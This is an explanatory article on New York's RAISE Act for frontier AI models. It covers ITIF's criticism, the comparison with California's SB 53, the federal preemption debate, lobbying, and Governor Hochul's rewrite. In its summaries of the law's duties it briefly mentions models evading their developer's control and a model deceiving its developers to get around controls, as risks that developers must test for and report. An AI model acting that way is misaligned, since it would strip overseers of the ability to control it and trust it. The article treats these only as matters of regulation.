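# ITIF's opposition to New York's RAISE Act

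## What is ITIF, and what did the RAISE Act require when it passed?

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is a New York law that requires companies building the most powerful artificial intelligence models to write and publish safety plans and to report dangerous incidents to the state. The legislature passed it on June 12, 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Accounts of the debate list the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, among the bill's critics. The disagreement is partly about what the bill required of AI companies and partly about whether a single state should impose such requirements.

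### ITIF and its funders

ITIF is a nonprofit that calls itself nonpartisan. Robert Atkinson founded it in 2006 and led it until May 4, 2026, when Daniel Castro took over as president, according to ITIF (2026). Its stated mission is to promote policies that "accelerate innovation and boost productivity". Its statement of principles holds that innovation is nearly always good, that businesses of every size usually do best with relatively few restrictions, and that policymakers should almost always err towards spurring innovation. ITIF also supports public money for research and takes credit for the regional innovation hubs in the CHIPS and Science Act, a federal law that funds the chip industry. It accepts regulation, provided that the rules cost as little as possible and apply to firms regardless of size. A bill that binds only companies above a spending threshold fits poorly with that last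 condition, though the principles are general and do not mention New York.

ITIF publishes much of its work on data and AI through the Center for Data Innovation. ITIF set up the Center in July 2013, as its *New policy research center focus data innovation* (2013) records, and Castro directed it before becoming ITIF's president. The Center's *About the Center* describes it as part of ITIF, with staff in Washington, London and Brussels and a remit that includes artificial intelligence.

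ITIF's money comes from corporations, foundations and individuals. Its undated list *Our Supporters* names those who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, including Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and SpaceX, as well as drug companies, railways, Walmart and some family foundations. OpenAI is not on the list. Several of these donors build the kind of model that the RAISE Act regulates, so they have a direct stake in the subject. The list gives no amounts, and it cannot show what share of the budget AI companies provide or whether their money affects what the analysts write. ITIF's internal code of ethics commits it to editorial independence.

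### Which models and companies the bill covered

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the bill, and Gounardes introduced the Senate version on March 27, 2025. The legislature passed the final rewrite, S6953-B, which Open States, a database of state legislation, dates to June 9, three days before the vote. The full text is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025).

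Coverage under the act depends on two definitions, one for the model and one for the company. A "frontier model" is a model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and 10^26 is a hundred trillion trillion. The developer calculates the cost by pricing the computing used in the final training run at average published US cloud rates on the day training began. A company that owns its chips therefore cannot avoid coverage by counting only its electricity bill. Failed runs and early experiments are excluded.

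The bill also counted a cheaper model as a frontier model if a developer made it by distilling a frontier model and its own computing cost passed $5 million. In distillation, a smaller model trains on a large model's answers to many prompts until it can do much of what the large one does, using far less computing. A rule based on training cost alone would miss such a model, even if it were nearly as capable as the original.

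The Act's duties applied to "large developers", meaning companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. One full-sized frontier model already costs that much, so the spending test matters only for companies that just distil other companies' models. A company that spent $6 million on each distilled model would have to produce seventeen before the duties applied. Universities were exempt for academic research, and anyone who bought all the rights to a frontier model took over the seller's obligations.

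The bill covered any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, regardless of where the company was based. In practice, that includes any major model New Yorkers can use.

### What large developers had to do

Nearly every duty refers to "critical harm", which the bill defined narrowly. The harm had to involve at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, and the developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model had to cause or materially enable it. It also had to come about either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that, if a person did it, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. A $2 billion theft by a gang that used a chatbot for planning but directed each step itself would not qualify. If a human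 did the damage, the developer was responsible for it only if its own activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was foreseeable as a probable consequence, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm.

Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to put in place a written safety and security protocol. It had to describe the company's precautions against critical harm, its defences against theft or misuse of the model, and its testing procedure in detail. The tests had to cover, among other things, whether someone could modify the model or combine it with other software in dangerous ways, and whether it could evade the control of its developer or user. The protocol also had to name senior staff responsible for compliance.

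The developer then had to publish the protocol and send a copy to the state attorney general and the state Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. It could redact trade secrets, private information about employees and customers, and anything whose release would endanger the public. But both offices could see, on request, a version with only the redactions that federal law required. The developer had to keep the full protocol for as long as the model was in use and for five years afterward.

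The developer had to record test results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and keep them for the same period, but the bill did not require it to publish them. *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025), a press release from the day of the vote, is less precise and lists "risk evaluations" among the things companies would have to publish. Under the bill's text, the public would have learned how a company tests its models, but not necessarily how the models performed.

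Each year, the developer had to review the protocol in light of its models' new capabilities and industry practice, and republish it after any material changes.

Safety incidents had to reach the attorney general and the emergency agency within 72 hours. The clock started when the developer learned of the incident, or learned enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. Critical harm itself counted, of course. So did four kinds of warning sign:

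- a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for;
- the theft, leak or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does);
- a critical failure of the developer's technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of the model.

Developers had to report a warning sign only if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". This condition kept the list from covering every odd thing a chatbot does unprompted, but it left much to the developer's judgement, at least at first. The report needed only the date, the reason the event qualified, and a plain statement of what happened.

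The bill's heaviest obligation barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of ...". The bill did not define "unreasonable" or set a numerical limit. It also did not require a licence or state approval before release. The company would decide whether to deploy a model, and the attorney general could challenge that decision in court. Deployment included a company's own use of a model for purposes other than developing and testing models or complying with the law. The restriction did not cover training, so a company could build a model too dangerous to release as long as it did not deploy it.

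### Penalties, and what dropped out before the vote

Only the attorney general could sue under the act. Civil penalties depended on the severity of the violation, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. A court could also order a company to stop the violation.

The version of the RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 did not require outside audits or include its own whistleblower protections. Descriptions of the bill differ on these points because the first print, S6953, contained both provisions. That print, which is also in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year and publish the auditor's report with redactions. It also barred developers from silencing or punishing employees, including contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers, who reported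 a risk of critical harm. An employee who suffered retaliation could receive a penalty of up to $10,000.

The penalties also changed. The March draft capped them at a share of the developer's total spending on computing to train its frontier models, 5 percent for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones. The bill that passed in June set fixed caps instead, which were harsher for companies that had spent less than $200 million and milder for those that had spent more. For a first violation, a company that had spent $2 billion would have risked a penalty of up to $100 million under the March draft, but only $10 million under the June bill. The sponsors had given up a good deal before negotiations with Hochul began, and most of it benefited the largest companies.

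### The California veto and the federal moratorium

California's legislature had already passed a similar bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of large models, and the firms that rented them computing power, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee them. Developers would have needed the ability to switch off models under their control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) to the state senate, he objected mainly that the bill picked out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were. He argued that small specialised models might prove just as dangerous and that the bill would give the public a false sense of security.

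The RAISE Act had no shutdown requirement, no new board and no duties for computing providers. It kept the thresholds based on computing and cost, so Newsom's central complaint also applies to it. The rule on distilled models addresses only a small part of that complaint. But Newsom did not object to a state acting alone. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, provided that it rested on evidence.

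By then, Washington was debating whether states should act, in a fight over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, and *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a guide for members of Congress, explains how courts apply that principle. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by writing into a statute that states may not regulate something. It can also preempt state law by implication, when federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves states no room (as with nuclear safety), when a company cannot obey both sets of rules, or when the state's rule obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Supporters of broad preemption want uniform national rules and trust the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents want states to be able to experiment and believe that governments closer to voters are more accountable.

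In June 2025 there was little basis for implied preemption in this field. Many AI companies had promised to write safety plans, but, as Gounardes pointed out, no law required them to. Express preemption was a much more immediate threat. On May 22, three weeks before New York's vote, the House of Representatives had passed a budget bill containing a ten-year ban on the enforcement of state AI laws. The vote was 215 to 214, according to *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The House exempted state laws that carry criminal penalties, but this would not have helped New York, since the RAISE Act's penalties were civil. The clause also did not replace the state rules with federal safety rules, which Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, treats as one of its main faults.

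Senate rules require budget bills to deal with budgets, so Senator Ted Cruz recast the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. States that wanted additional funds would have to leave their AI laws unenforced. Forty state attorneys general and seventeen Republican governors opposed this. Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn then agreed on a five-year version with exemptions, but the deal collapsed during the final night of voting, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*, and Blackburn joined the effort to strike the ban. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

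The vote removed the immediate federal obstacle to the RAISE Act, which had not yet gone to Hochul, but the campaign for preemption continued. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws. The National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026) describes the order as combining pressure on federal funding with a plan for a national framework. New York enacted the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

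## What did ITIF object to, and how did the bill's supporters answer?

ITIF appears to have published nothing about the RAISE Act in 2025, while the legislature and the governor were considering it. The only known article from ITIF or its affiliate, the Center for Data Innovation, is Hodan Omaar's *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026), which the Center published in January, after Hochul had signed the law. It criticised the law, but it came too late to ask for a veto, and Omaar did not propose amendments. She wrote about the amended law and mentioned the June 2025 text only as an earlier, "more aggressive" version. The Center has since corrected the article because the original analysed provisions that lawmakers had already revised.

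The word "precedent" comes from a letter that nine other signatories sent to New York's legislative leaders in May 2025, and Omaar does not use it. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, made the request for a veto in June 2025 in its *NY RAISE Act Veto Request* (2025). Anyone who credits ITIF with a 2025 campaign against the bill may be confusing it with these groups. ITIF's general view of state AI laws is well documented, though, and Omaar's article applies it to New York.

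### Two states, two sets of filings

When Hochul signed the bill, she said it built on California's law and created a "unified benchmark" among the leading tech states, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* (2025). The California law is SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Like the RAISE Act, it requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Omaar accepts that the two laws have the same computing threshold, the same $500 million revenue threshold for large developers, and similar definitions of catastrophic harm. She objects that the same companies must therefore answer to two states for the same risks, and that satisfying one state does not satisfy the other.

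Omaar points to three differences between New York's rules and California's. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York makes them disclose everyone who owns 5 percent or more of the company. It also bills large developers for the cost of the office that oversees them, whereas California pays for oversight from its general budget. She calls the result a "compliance tax" that moves money from safety research into administration.

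The gap in reporting times is narrower than this comparison suggests, because both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours in the most urgent cases. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* gives that figure for New York, where it applies to an imminent danger of death or serious injury, and Omaar (2025) had herself given it for California in *California's AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right*. For other incidents, the deadlines differ but do not conflict. A company that learns of an incident on the first of the month has until the fourth to tell New York and until the sixteenth to tell California. It can meet both deadlines by telling both states on the fourth, though it loses twelve days in which it could have investigated before reporting to either state.

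Omaar also lists whistleblower protections among the features the two laws share, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's final act left them out. Omaar does not estimate the cost of any of the duplication. An ownership statement and a second incident report are unlikely to take much away from safety research at companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The fees might matter more, depending on how much the office spends.

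Of the three differences, only the 72-hour deadline was in the June 2025 text, which had no fees and no ownership filing. That version also duplicated nothing when it passed, since no state had yet enacted a law of this kind. But once California had SB 53, the June text would have matched it much less closely than the amended law does. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, an October 2025 article, describes several gaps between the two. New York would have required safety plans to contain "reasonable protections" and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. It would also have covered companies that spend heavily on training but earn little, as observers believe Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence does, whereas most of SB 53 applies only to companies with large revenues. Omaar's case would therefore have been stronger against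 the bill the legislature passed than it is against the law she wrote about.

Part of the industry disagreed with her about that law. Tech:NYC, a trade group that includes Google and Meta, had opposed the June text, but its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) called the alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that technology lobbyists had negotiated the closer match by arguing that companies needed uniform state rules, while the sponsors won stronger incident reporting. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment commentary, also gives the convergence more weight than the differences, which it calls minor but meaningful.

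### Does variation between states make AI less safe?

Omaar argues that the differences between the two states' laws harm safety as well as innovation. She reasons that either New York is right to want faster reports and California's law is inadequate, or California is right and New York's additions are unnecessary. In her view, each state has written a provisional judgement into law, when the country should be improving one set of safeguards over time.

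Half a year earlier, Bores had defended variation between states in WXXI News' *NY lawmakers want to avoid 'critical harm' by AI* (2025), saying that the beauty of the federal system is that states can "experiment to try new things". On this view, nobody yet knows the best reporting deadline, and trying two is a way to find out. Congress can copy the 72-hour rule if it produces early and useful warnings, or copy California's if the 72-hour reports turn out to be hurried and uninformative. Omaar concedes that workable standards are hard to design and will have to evolve, but this supports experimenting at least as well as it supports waiting for a national law. Congress can also lock in a bad judgement for the whole country.

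The June text was also less rigid than her argument implies. It fixed the thresholds and the deadline, but left companies to write and update their own safety plans. New York also revised its judgement by rewriting the law before it took effect, though that may not reassure companies that have to keep up with the changes.

Another disagreement is about how much a safety law should demand. In her article on California, Omaar praised SB 53 for letting firms publish their own safety frameworks and relying partly on public and market pressure to keep them honest, which she preferred to SB 1047's audits "against rigid safety mandates". In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation regards the same flexibility as the law's main defect. It argues that under SB 53 a company could announce that it does "essentially nothing"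 about a risk it considers unimportant, or abandon a promise by publishing an updated policy. The group contrasts this with the RAISE Act as passed in June, which required protections to be reasonable and gave the state some recourse if they were not.

That is a good argument for the June text over SB 53, if someone can say what "reasonable" means. The bill did not define unreasonable risk, and NetChoice complained that its approach was "exacting, yet vague". Ranjit Singh of Data & Society, a research institute, told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted the word, as with many other laws. Omaar did not discuss the June text's standard, so it is unclear whether she would have considered it a rigid mandate.

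### ITIF's case for leaving the rules to Congress

ITIF objected to state regulation of AI models before New York's bill existed. In ITIF's *Governor Newsom's Veto of CA AI Legislation Is a Win for Innovation* (2024), Castro, then a vice president, welcomed Newsom's veto of SB 1047 but rejected his suggestion that a California-only approach might be warranted. He argued that no single state should set the rules for the AI economy, and that a patchwork of conflicting laws would entangle American firms while competitors, particularly in China, moved ahead. He wanted Congress to "act promptly to preempt" further state laws.

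Castro also objected to the contents of SB 1047. He said its safety measures had no basis in evidence, and he preferred targeted laws, such as those on deepfakes, to broad rules for the underlying technology. Both versions of the RAISE Act regulate the underlying technology, so the same reasoning would count against them, though he did not mention New York.

A year later, Omaar was warmer about the contents of SB 53. She called incident reporting vital and whistleblower protections simple and effective, and wrote that the law could have been "imperfect but genuine progress" if Congress had passed it. But she objected that the revenue threshold penalised firms for their size rather than their risk, and that the computing threshold missed smaller but capable models. (The RAISE Act's June 2025 text had no revenue test, but its $100 million spending test would presumably have drawn a similar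 complaint.) She considered these flaws tolerable in a federal law, but argued that in a state law even the merits "collapse", because other states would imitate California's idea without copying its details, as they had with privacy. She also rejected the reply that California could set a national standard because it hosts 32 of the 50 leading AI companies. She argued that those companies operate everywhere and would still have to obey other states' rules.

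ITIF promoted this argument as the work of a "tech think tank" in *Tech Think Tank Argues California's New AI Law Harms National Efforts* (2025), a notice about press coverage of the article, so it is fair to treat the argument as close to ITIF's own position.

Omaar goes further than her evidence when she writes that state action causes harmful fragmentation "by definition". If two states passed identical laws and accepted each other's filings, companies would have little duplicate work. In her article on New York, she complains that compliance in one state does not count in the other, but she does not suggest this arrangement, which would fix the problem.

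The bill's sponsors agreed with ITIF that a federal law would be best. Bores told WXXI News that AI policy should in many ways be federal, but that federal lawmakers "haven't done anything there". Gounardes told Transformer that Congress "can't seem to legislate its way out of a paper bag". Bores also said that the best version would be a federal one, but that "the optimal version is one that exists".

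Omaar had tried to answer this in October 2025, when California's supporters were making the same point. She argued that acting first was self-defeating because a state law backed by Democrats would become the left-most position in the federal debate, and Republicans such as Senator Ted Cruz would define themselves against it and push any compromise further away. The New York vote is some evidence against this prediction. Bores noted in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, an opinion piece he wrote while the bill awaited Hochul's signature, that a majority of Republican legislators had supported the bill. Republicans in the US Senate may vote differently from those in Albany, but the Albany votes suggest that safety plans and incident reports need not divide the parties.

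She also wrote that state regulators cannot compel developers beyond their borders or control how people in other states use a model, so only the federal government can manage the risk nationally. She is right about misuse in other states, but her point about developers is less convincing because the June text applied to companies based outside New York. A company that sells the same model across the country would probably write one safety plan for it, and people in every state would get whatever protection the plan provides.

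ITIF has also supported preemption when Congress had no safety law ready to replace state laws. In June 2026, ITIF's Ash Johnson said Congress had made a mistake in 2025 by removing the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from its spending bill. Johnson was responding to reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn was negotiating with the White House over a package that would combine preemption with bills on children's online safety and digital replicas. ITIF wanted Congress to pass preemption separately from those bills. Johnson argued that existing laws and regulations were flexible enough to govern AI effectively and would continue to apply.

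This is hard to reconcile with Omaar's position that federal regulation is "necessary" to manage catastrophic risks. If existing law is enough, a new federal safety law is at most useful. If existing law is not enough, a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws would have left a gap until Congress acted, as the sponsors feared. Different people wrote these statements about different proposals, so some variation is natural. ITIF has consistently said that Congress should decide, but its position on what Congress should require has been much less consistent. Hochul opposed the moratorium in June 2025, before she had taken a position on the RAISE Act. She wrote to Senate leaders that the moratorium undermined the states' "fundamental right and responsibility" to protect their citizens, WXXI News reported.

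### Evidence from cybersecurity and Europe

The sponsors also argued that the bill would not do the economic damage its opponents predicted. Bores argued that competition pushes developers to test less. If one company tests a model for six months and a rival tests for three and launches first, the first company loses customers, so it cuts its own testing to three months the next time, then two, then one. He argued that a legal minimum stops this because no company can gain by going below it. If he is right, some of the money spent on compliance pays for safety work that companies would otherwise cut to compete. As a reply to Omaar's claim that compliance takes money away from safety research, this is stronger for testing and safety plans than for ownership statements, which make no model safer.

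Bores offered New York's cybersecurity laws as proof that such minimums work, and said they had not driven Wall Street to Delaware. The state set security requirements for financial institutions in 2017, and in 2019 the SHIELD Act extended data-security duties to any business that handles New Yorkers' information. Companies must maintain security programmes and report breaches, and the attorney general can sue those that do not.

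This is decent evidence that a state can regulate a rich industry without driving it out. But it provides little evidence about the cost of complying, and none about the cost of complying with many states' laws at once, which is what worries ITIF. The comparison with relocation is also imperfect, because a developer would have had to keep its model out of New York to avoid the RAISE Act, not just move its offices.

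The bill's sponsors also cited the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code connected to the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had agreed to follow it. In an August 21, 2025 statement, *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores* (Gounardes, 2025), the sponsors said this proved that claims that the bill was impossible to follow were "always a lie". When California enacted SB 53 a month later, they made a similar argument in *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* (New York State Senate, 2025), saying the law showed that safeguards were "both necessary and possible".

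The companies' acceptance of the code makes it hard to argue that they cannot write safety plans. It does not show that they could easily bear New York's penalties or comply with its ban on deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk. It also does not answer the duplication argument, since a company that already reports to the EU and California would have to report to New York as well. NetChoice drew the opposite lesson from Europe, warning that EU-style rules had harmed technological advancement and economic growth.

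### The May 2025 coalition letter

The most thorough criticism of the bill before it passed was the May 2025 letter in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. The signatories included NetChoice, R Street, TechFreedom, Chamber of Progress and several software trade associations. They objected to annual independent audits and to fines tied to a company's spending on computing, both of which the sponsors removed before the June vote. They also feared that developers might need approval before releasing a model, which the June text did not require.

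Some of ITIF's other objections fit the June text poorly. ITIF said the bill would hurt startups, but its spending threshold excluded all but the best-funded ones. ITIF also compared the bill to holding a car manufacturer responsible for every accident on the road. The June text limited responsibility for other people's misuse, so it was closer to holding the manufacturer responsible for bad brakes.

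Two of the signatories' points held up better after the bill was rewritten. They asked why the bill exempted Empire AI, the state's university research consortium, if the models were inherently dangerous. The June text still exempted universities doing academic research. They also said the sponsors had not shown that the benefits would exceed the costs. Bores later cited students without scientific training who had used chatbots to identify, in under an hour, viruses that could cause a pandemic. That is evidence of a risk, but identifying a virus falls far short of making one, and the example does not show how much a published safety plan would reduce the danger.

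In discussing the bill's reach beyond New York, the letter's signatories said that it would make the state a "de facto national regulator" and set a precedent that could "chill innovation nationwide". ITIF's complaint is nearly the opposite, since Omaar thinks that no state can regulate nationally and that each will add its own layer of rules. Both complaints could be partly right if companies adopt the strictest state's safety standards across the country and still have to file separate paperwork in each state.

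## What did Governor Hochul change, and which objections did the changes meet?

Hochul kept the bill's central idea, that companies building the largest models should publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents, but replaced nearly all of its wording with language from California's law. She also removed the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk and cut the maximum fines by at least 90 percent. These changes gave the industry much of what it had asked for but did far less to address ITIF's main objection, that states should not make these rules at all.

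### Six months of lobbying

Opponents had half a year to persuade Hochul, because a New York governor can wait months before asking the legislature to send over a bill. Andrews explains in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that once the bill arrives, the governor has ten days to act if the legislature is in session and thirty if it is not. A bill she has not acted on by the end of the year dies, which New Yorkers call a pocket veto.

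The best-documented campaign came from the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer found that the group signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in 2025. From the start of June, it spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Its Google ads on the RAISE Act appeared more than six million times, and some of its Facebook ads gave readers a form letter to send to the governor. Chamber of Progress, which had signed the May coalition letter, wrote to Hochul that the bill lacked "a clear policy rationale".

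The AI Alliance, an association of technology companies and universities, told legislative leaders that the bill would effectively block the release of open-source models. Developers publish these models for anyone to modify and cannot control what others do with them. Field (2025), in *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, estimated that the Alliance had spent between $17,000 and $25,000 in a month on ads that may have reached more than two million people.

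Bores told Transformer that he had shown the leading AI companies two drafts before introducing the bill. He said some gave detailed comments, while California venture capital groups declined to negotiate over the text and later paid to defeat it. They also targeted him personally. While Bores was running for Congress, a super PAC in the Leading the Future network, which had promised to spend $100 million on the midterm elections, ran an ad attacking him over the bill. The American Prospect noted that the investor Ron Conway, who backs the network, had recently donated to Hochul's campaign. The donation does not show why she changed the bill as she did.

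Supporters also lobbied Hochul. More than 150 New York parents signed a letter to her on December 12, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2025), which helped organise it. The sponsors later said that opponents had spent "millions". Transformer traced hundreds of thousands of dollars in spending in New York, but the San Francisco Public Press describes a multimillion-dollar campaign that also covered California.

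No evidence has emerged that ITIF influenced the changes. Transformer's account of the lobbying does not mention ITIF, and Omaar's article came too late to affect the terms.

### Hochul's proposal and what the sponsors won back

In early December, Hochul proposed replacing the entire bill with the text of SB 53, with minimal changes, as Lapowsky first reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act...*. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reported that the provisions to be removed included the release ban, the requirement that safety plans reasonably reduce risk, and coverage of future foreign models such as those of China's DeepSeek. Hochul's draft also extended the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days, according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*. Gounardes responded on X that New York could lead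 on AI safety or "cave to the pressure" of technology companies and investors.

Hochul at first treated her draft as a best offer, but the sponsors rejected it. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still got some wins* describes how they then started from California's text and bargained for stronger terms. They recovered the 72-hour deadline and the rule that it starts once a company reasonably believes an incident has happened. They also won a new state office that can write rules, and higher fines for repeat violations. Hochul had reportedly wanted a flat $1 million maximum, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

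Some of the bargaining was over single words. California's SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" risks, while New York's version requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A fairly general statement of policy could satisfy the California law. New York's attorney general can seek a fine for an inadequate document, so the added words could matter, but a court would have to decide how much detail is enough.

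The sponsors did not get the release ban or the test based on spending restored. Bores still argued that the deal had proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety", and Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country. That is fair on deadlines and rule-making, but California's law is stronger on whistleblowers. The negotiators copied most of SB 53 but left out its rules that forbid developers to retaliate against safety staff who report catastrophic risks and require large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

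### How Hochul signed one text on the promise of another

A New York governor who dislikes parts of a bill can agree to sign it if the legislature promises to amend it afterwards. The follow-up bill is called a chapter amendment because the state calls an enacted law a "chapter". Hochul has actively used this procedure as an alternative to vetoes, Berman and Oberfield note in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025).

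On December 19, 2025, Hochul signed the June text and issued a memo setting out her agreement with the legislature. She wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In exchange for her signature, the legislature would add published frameworks with standard criteria, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and a new office to receive the reports. The memo also said that if an incident involved a model that an outsider had modified, the developer could describe the limits of its knowledge when reporting it. The chapter amendment has no such clause, but it lets developers correct their reports later.

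Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) pointed out that the wording of the deal was not yet public when Hochul signed the bill. This helps explain why some early summaries mixed provisions from different versions. Lawmakers introduced the amendment in January, as A9449 in the Assembly and S8828 in the Senate. It repealed all of the June text and replaced it with a new article. Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

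Until then, the June text was the law. It was due to take effect 90 days after the December signing, on March 19 according to the law firm Alston & Bird. On paper, the release ban and the $30 million fines applied for eight days, but the attorney general had little reason to enforce a text that was about to be replaced.

### The June text, SB 53 and the amended law

The amended law is Article 44-B of New York's General Business Law, and the Legislature has published its text in A9449. The full text of SB 53 is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

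| | June 2025 text | SB 53 | Amended law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Same as SB 53 |
| Companies with the full duties | Over $100 million spent on training frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue the previous year, including affiliates | Same as SB 53 |
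| Harm threshold | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Same as SB 53 |
| Release ban | Yes, for unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | None |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life or of serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life or of serious injury |
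| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Office receiving reports | Attorney general and Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Fees | None | None | Large developers share the cost of administering the law |
| Rule-making power | None | Limited to recognising equivalent federal incident rules | Broad, including possible new reporting duties |
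| Start date | March 19, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

The amended law covers fewer crimes by unsupervised models than the June text did: only cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion and theft. It is broader in other ways, because it lowers the harm threshold and adds the risk of a model evading its developer's or user's control.

The amended law kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but considerably narrowed which incidents count. Under the June text, developers had to report the theft of a model's weights if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. Under the amended law, they must report such a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. The San Francisco Public Press reports that just 12 lines copied from California made this change, which it describes as turning an early warning system into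 "post-disaster documentation". This is largely right, but the law keeps one important warning sign. Developers must still report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The rewrite also requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results for every new frontier model, which the June text would have let them keep private. They must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from their internal use of their models, every three months or on another schedule agreed with the office. But the state lost the right to see a nearly unredacted safety plan on request, and the article no longer expressly allows the attorney general to seek a court order stopping a violation.

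### A developer with high spending and modest revenue

A hypothetical developer had $300 million in revenue last year and has spent $120 million on computing for training. All of that $120 million went on the final training run of one model, which used more than 10^26 operations and is available in New York.

Under the June text, this developer counts as large and has every duty in the bill. It must publish a safety protocol, keep detailed test records, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and withhold the model if releasing it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its first violation could bring a fine of up to $10 million.

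Under the amended law, the same company is a frontier developer but not a large one, because its revenue is below $500 million. When it releases a model, it must publish a short report with basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, and it must report critical safety incidents by the same deadlines as a large developer. It does not have to write a safety framework, publish risk assessments, disclose its owners or pay fees. Article 44-B sets no fine for the company if it breaches its duties, because the clause on fines covers only large frontier developers.

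If the company instead split its $120 million equally between two models, neither would pass the June text's $100 million cost test, so the company would have no duties under that text. The amended law has no cost test and would still apply if either model passed 10^26 operations.

### What became of the objections

The changes largely met the complaint that the bill was too vague. Hochul echoed that complaint in her memo, and the rewrite removed both the phrase "unreasonable risk" and the ban that depended on it. The changes also removed the basis for the coalition's fear that developers would need approval before releasing a model. However, a company can now find a serious risk, disclose it and release the model anyway if its own framework allows it. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized SB 53 for largely letting companies set their own standards, and that criticism therefore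 applies to New York's law too.

Removing the release ban also met most of the AI Alliance's objection about open-source models. The amended definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It also excludes risks from information already publicly available in a similar form.

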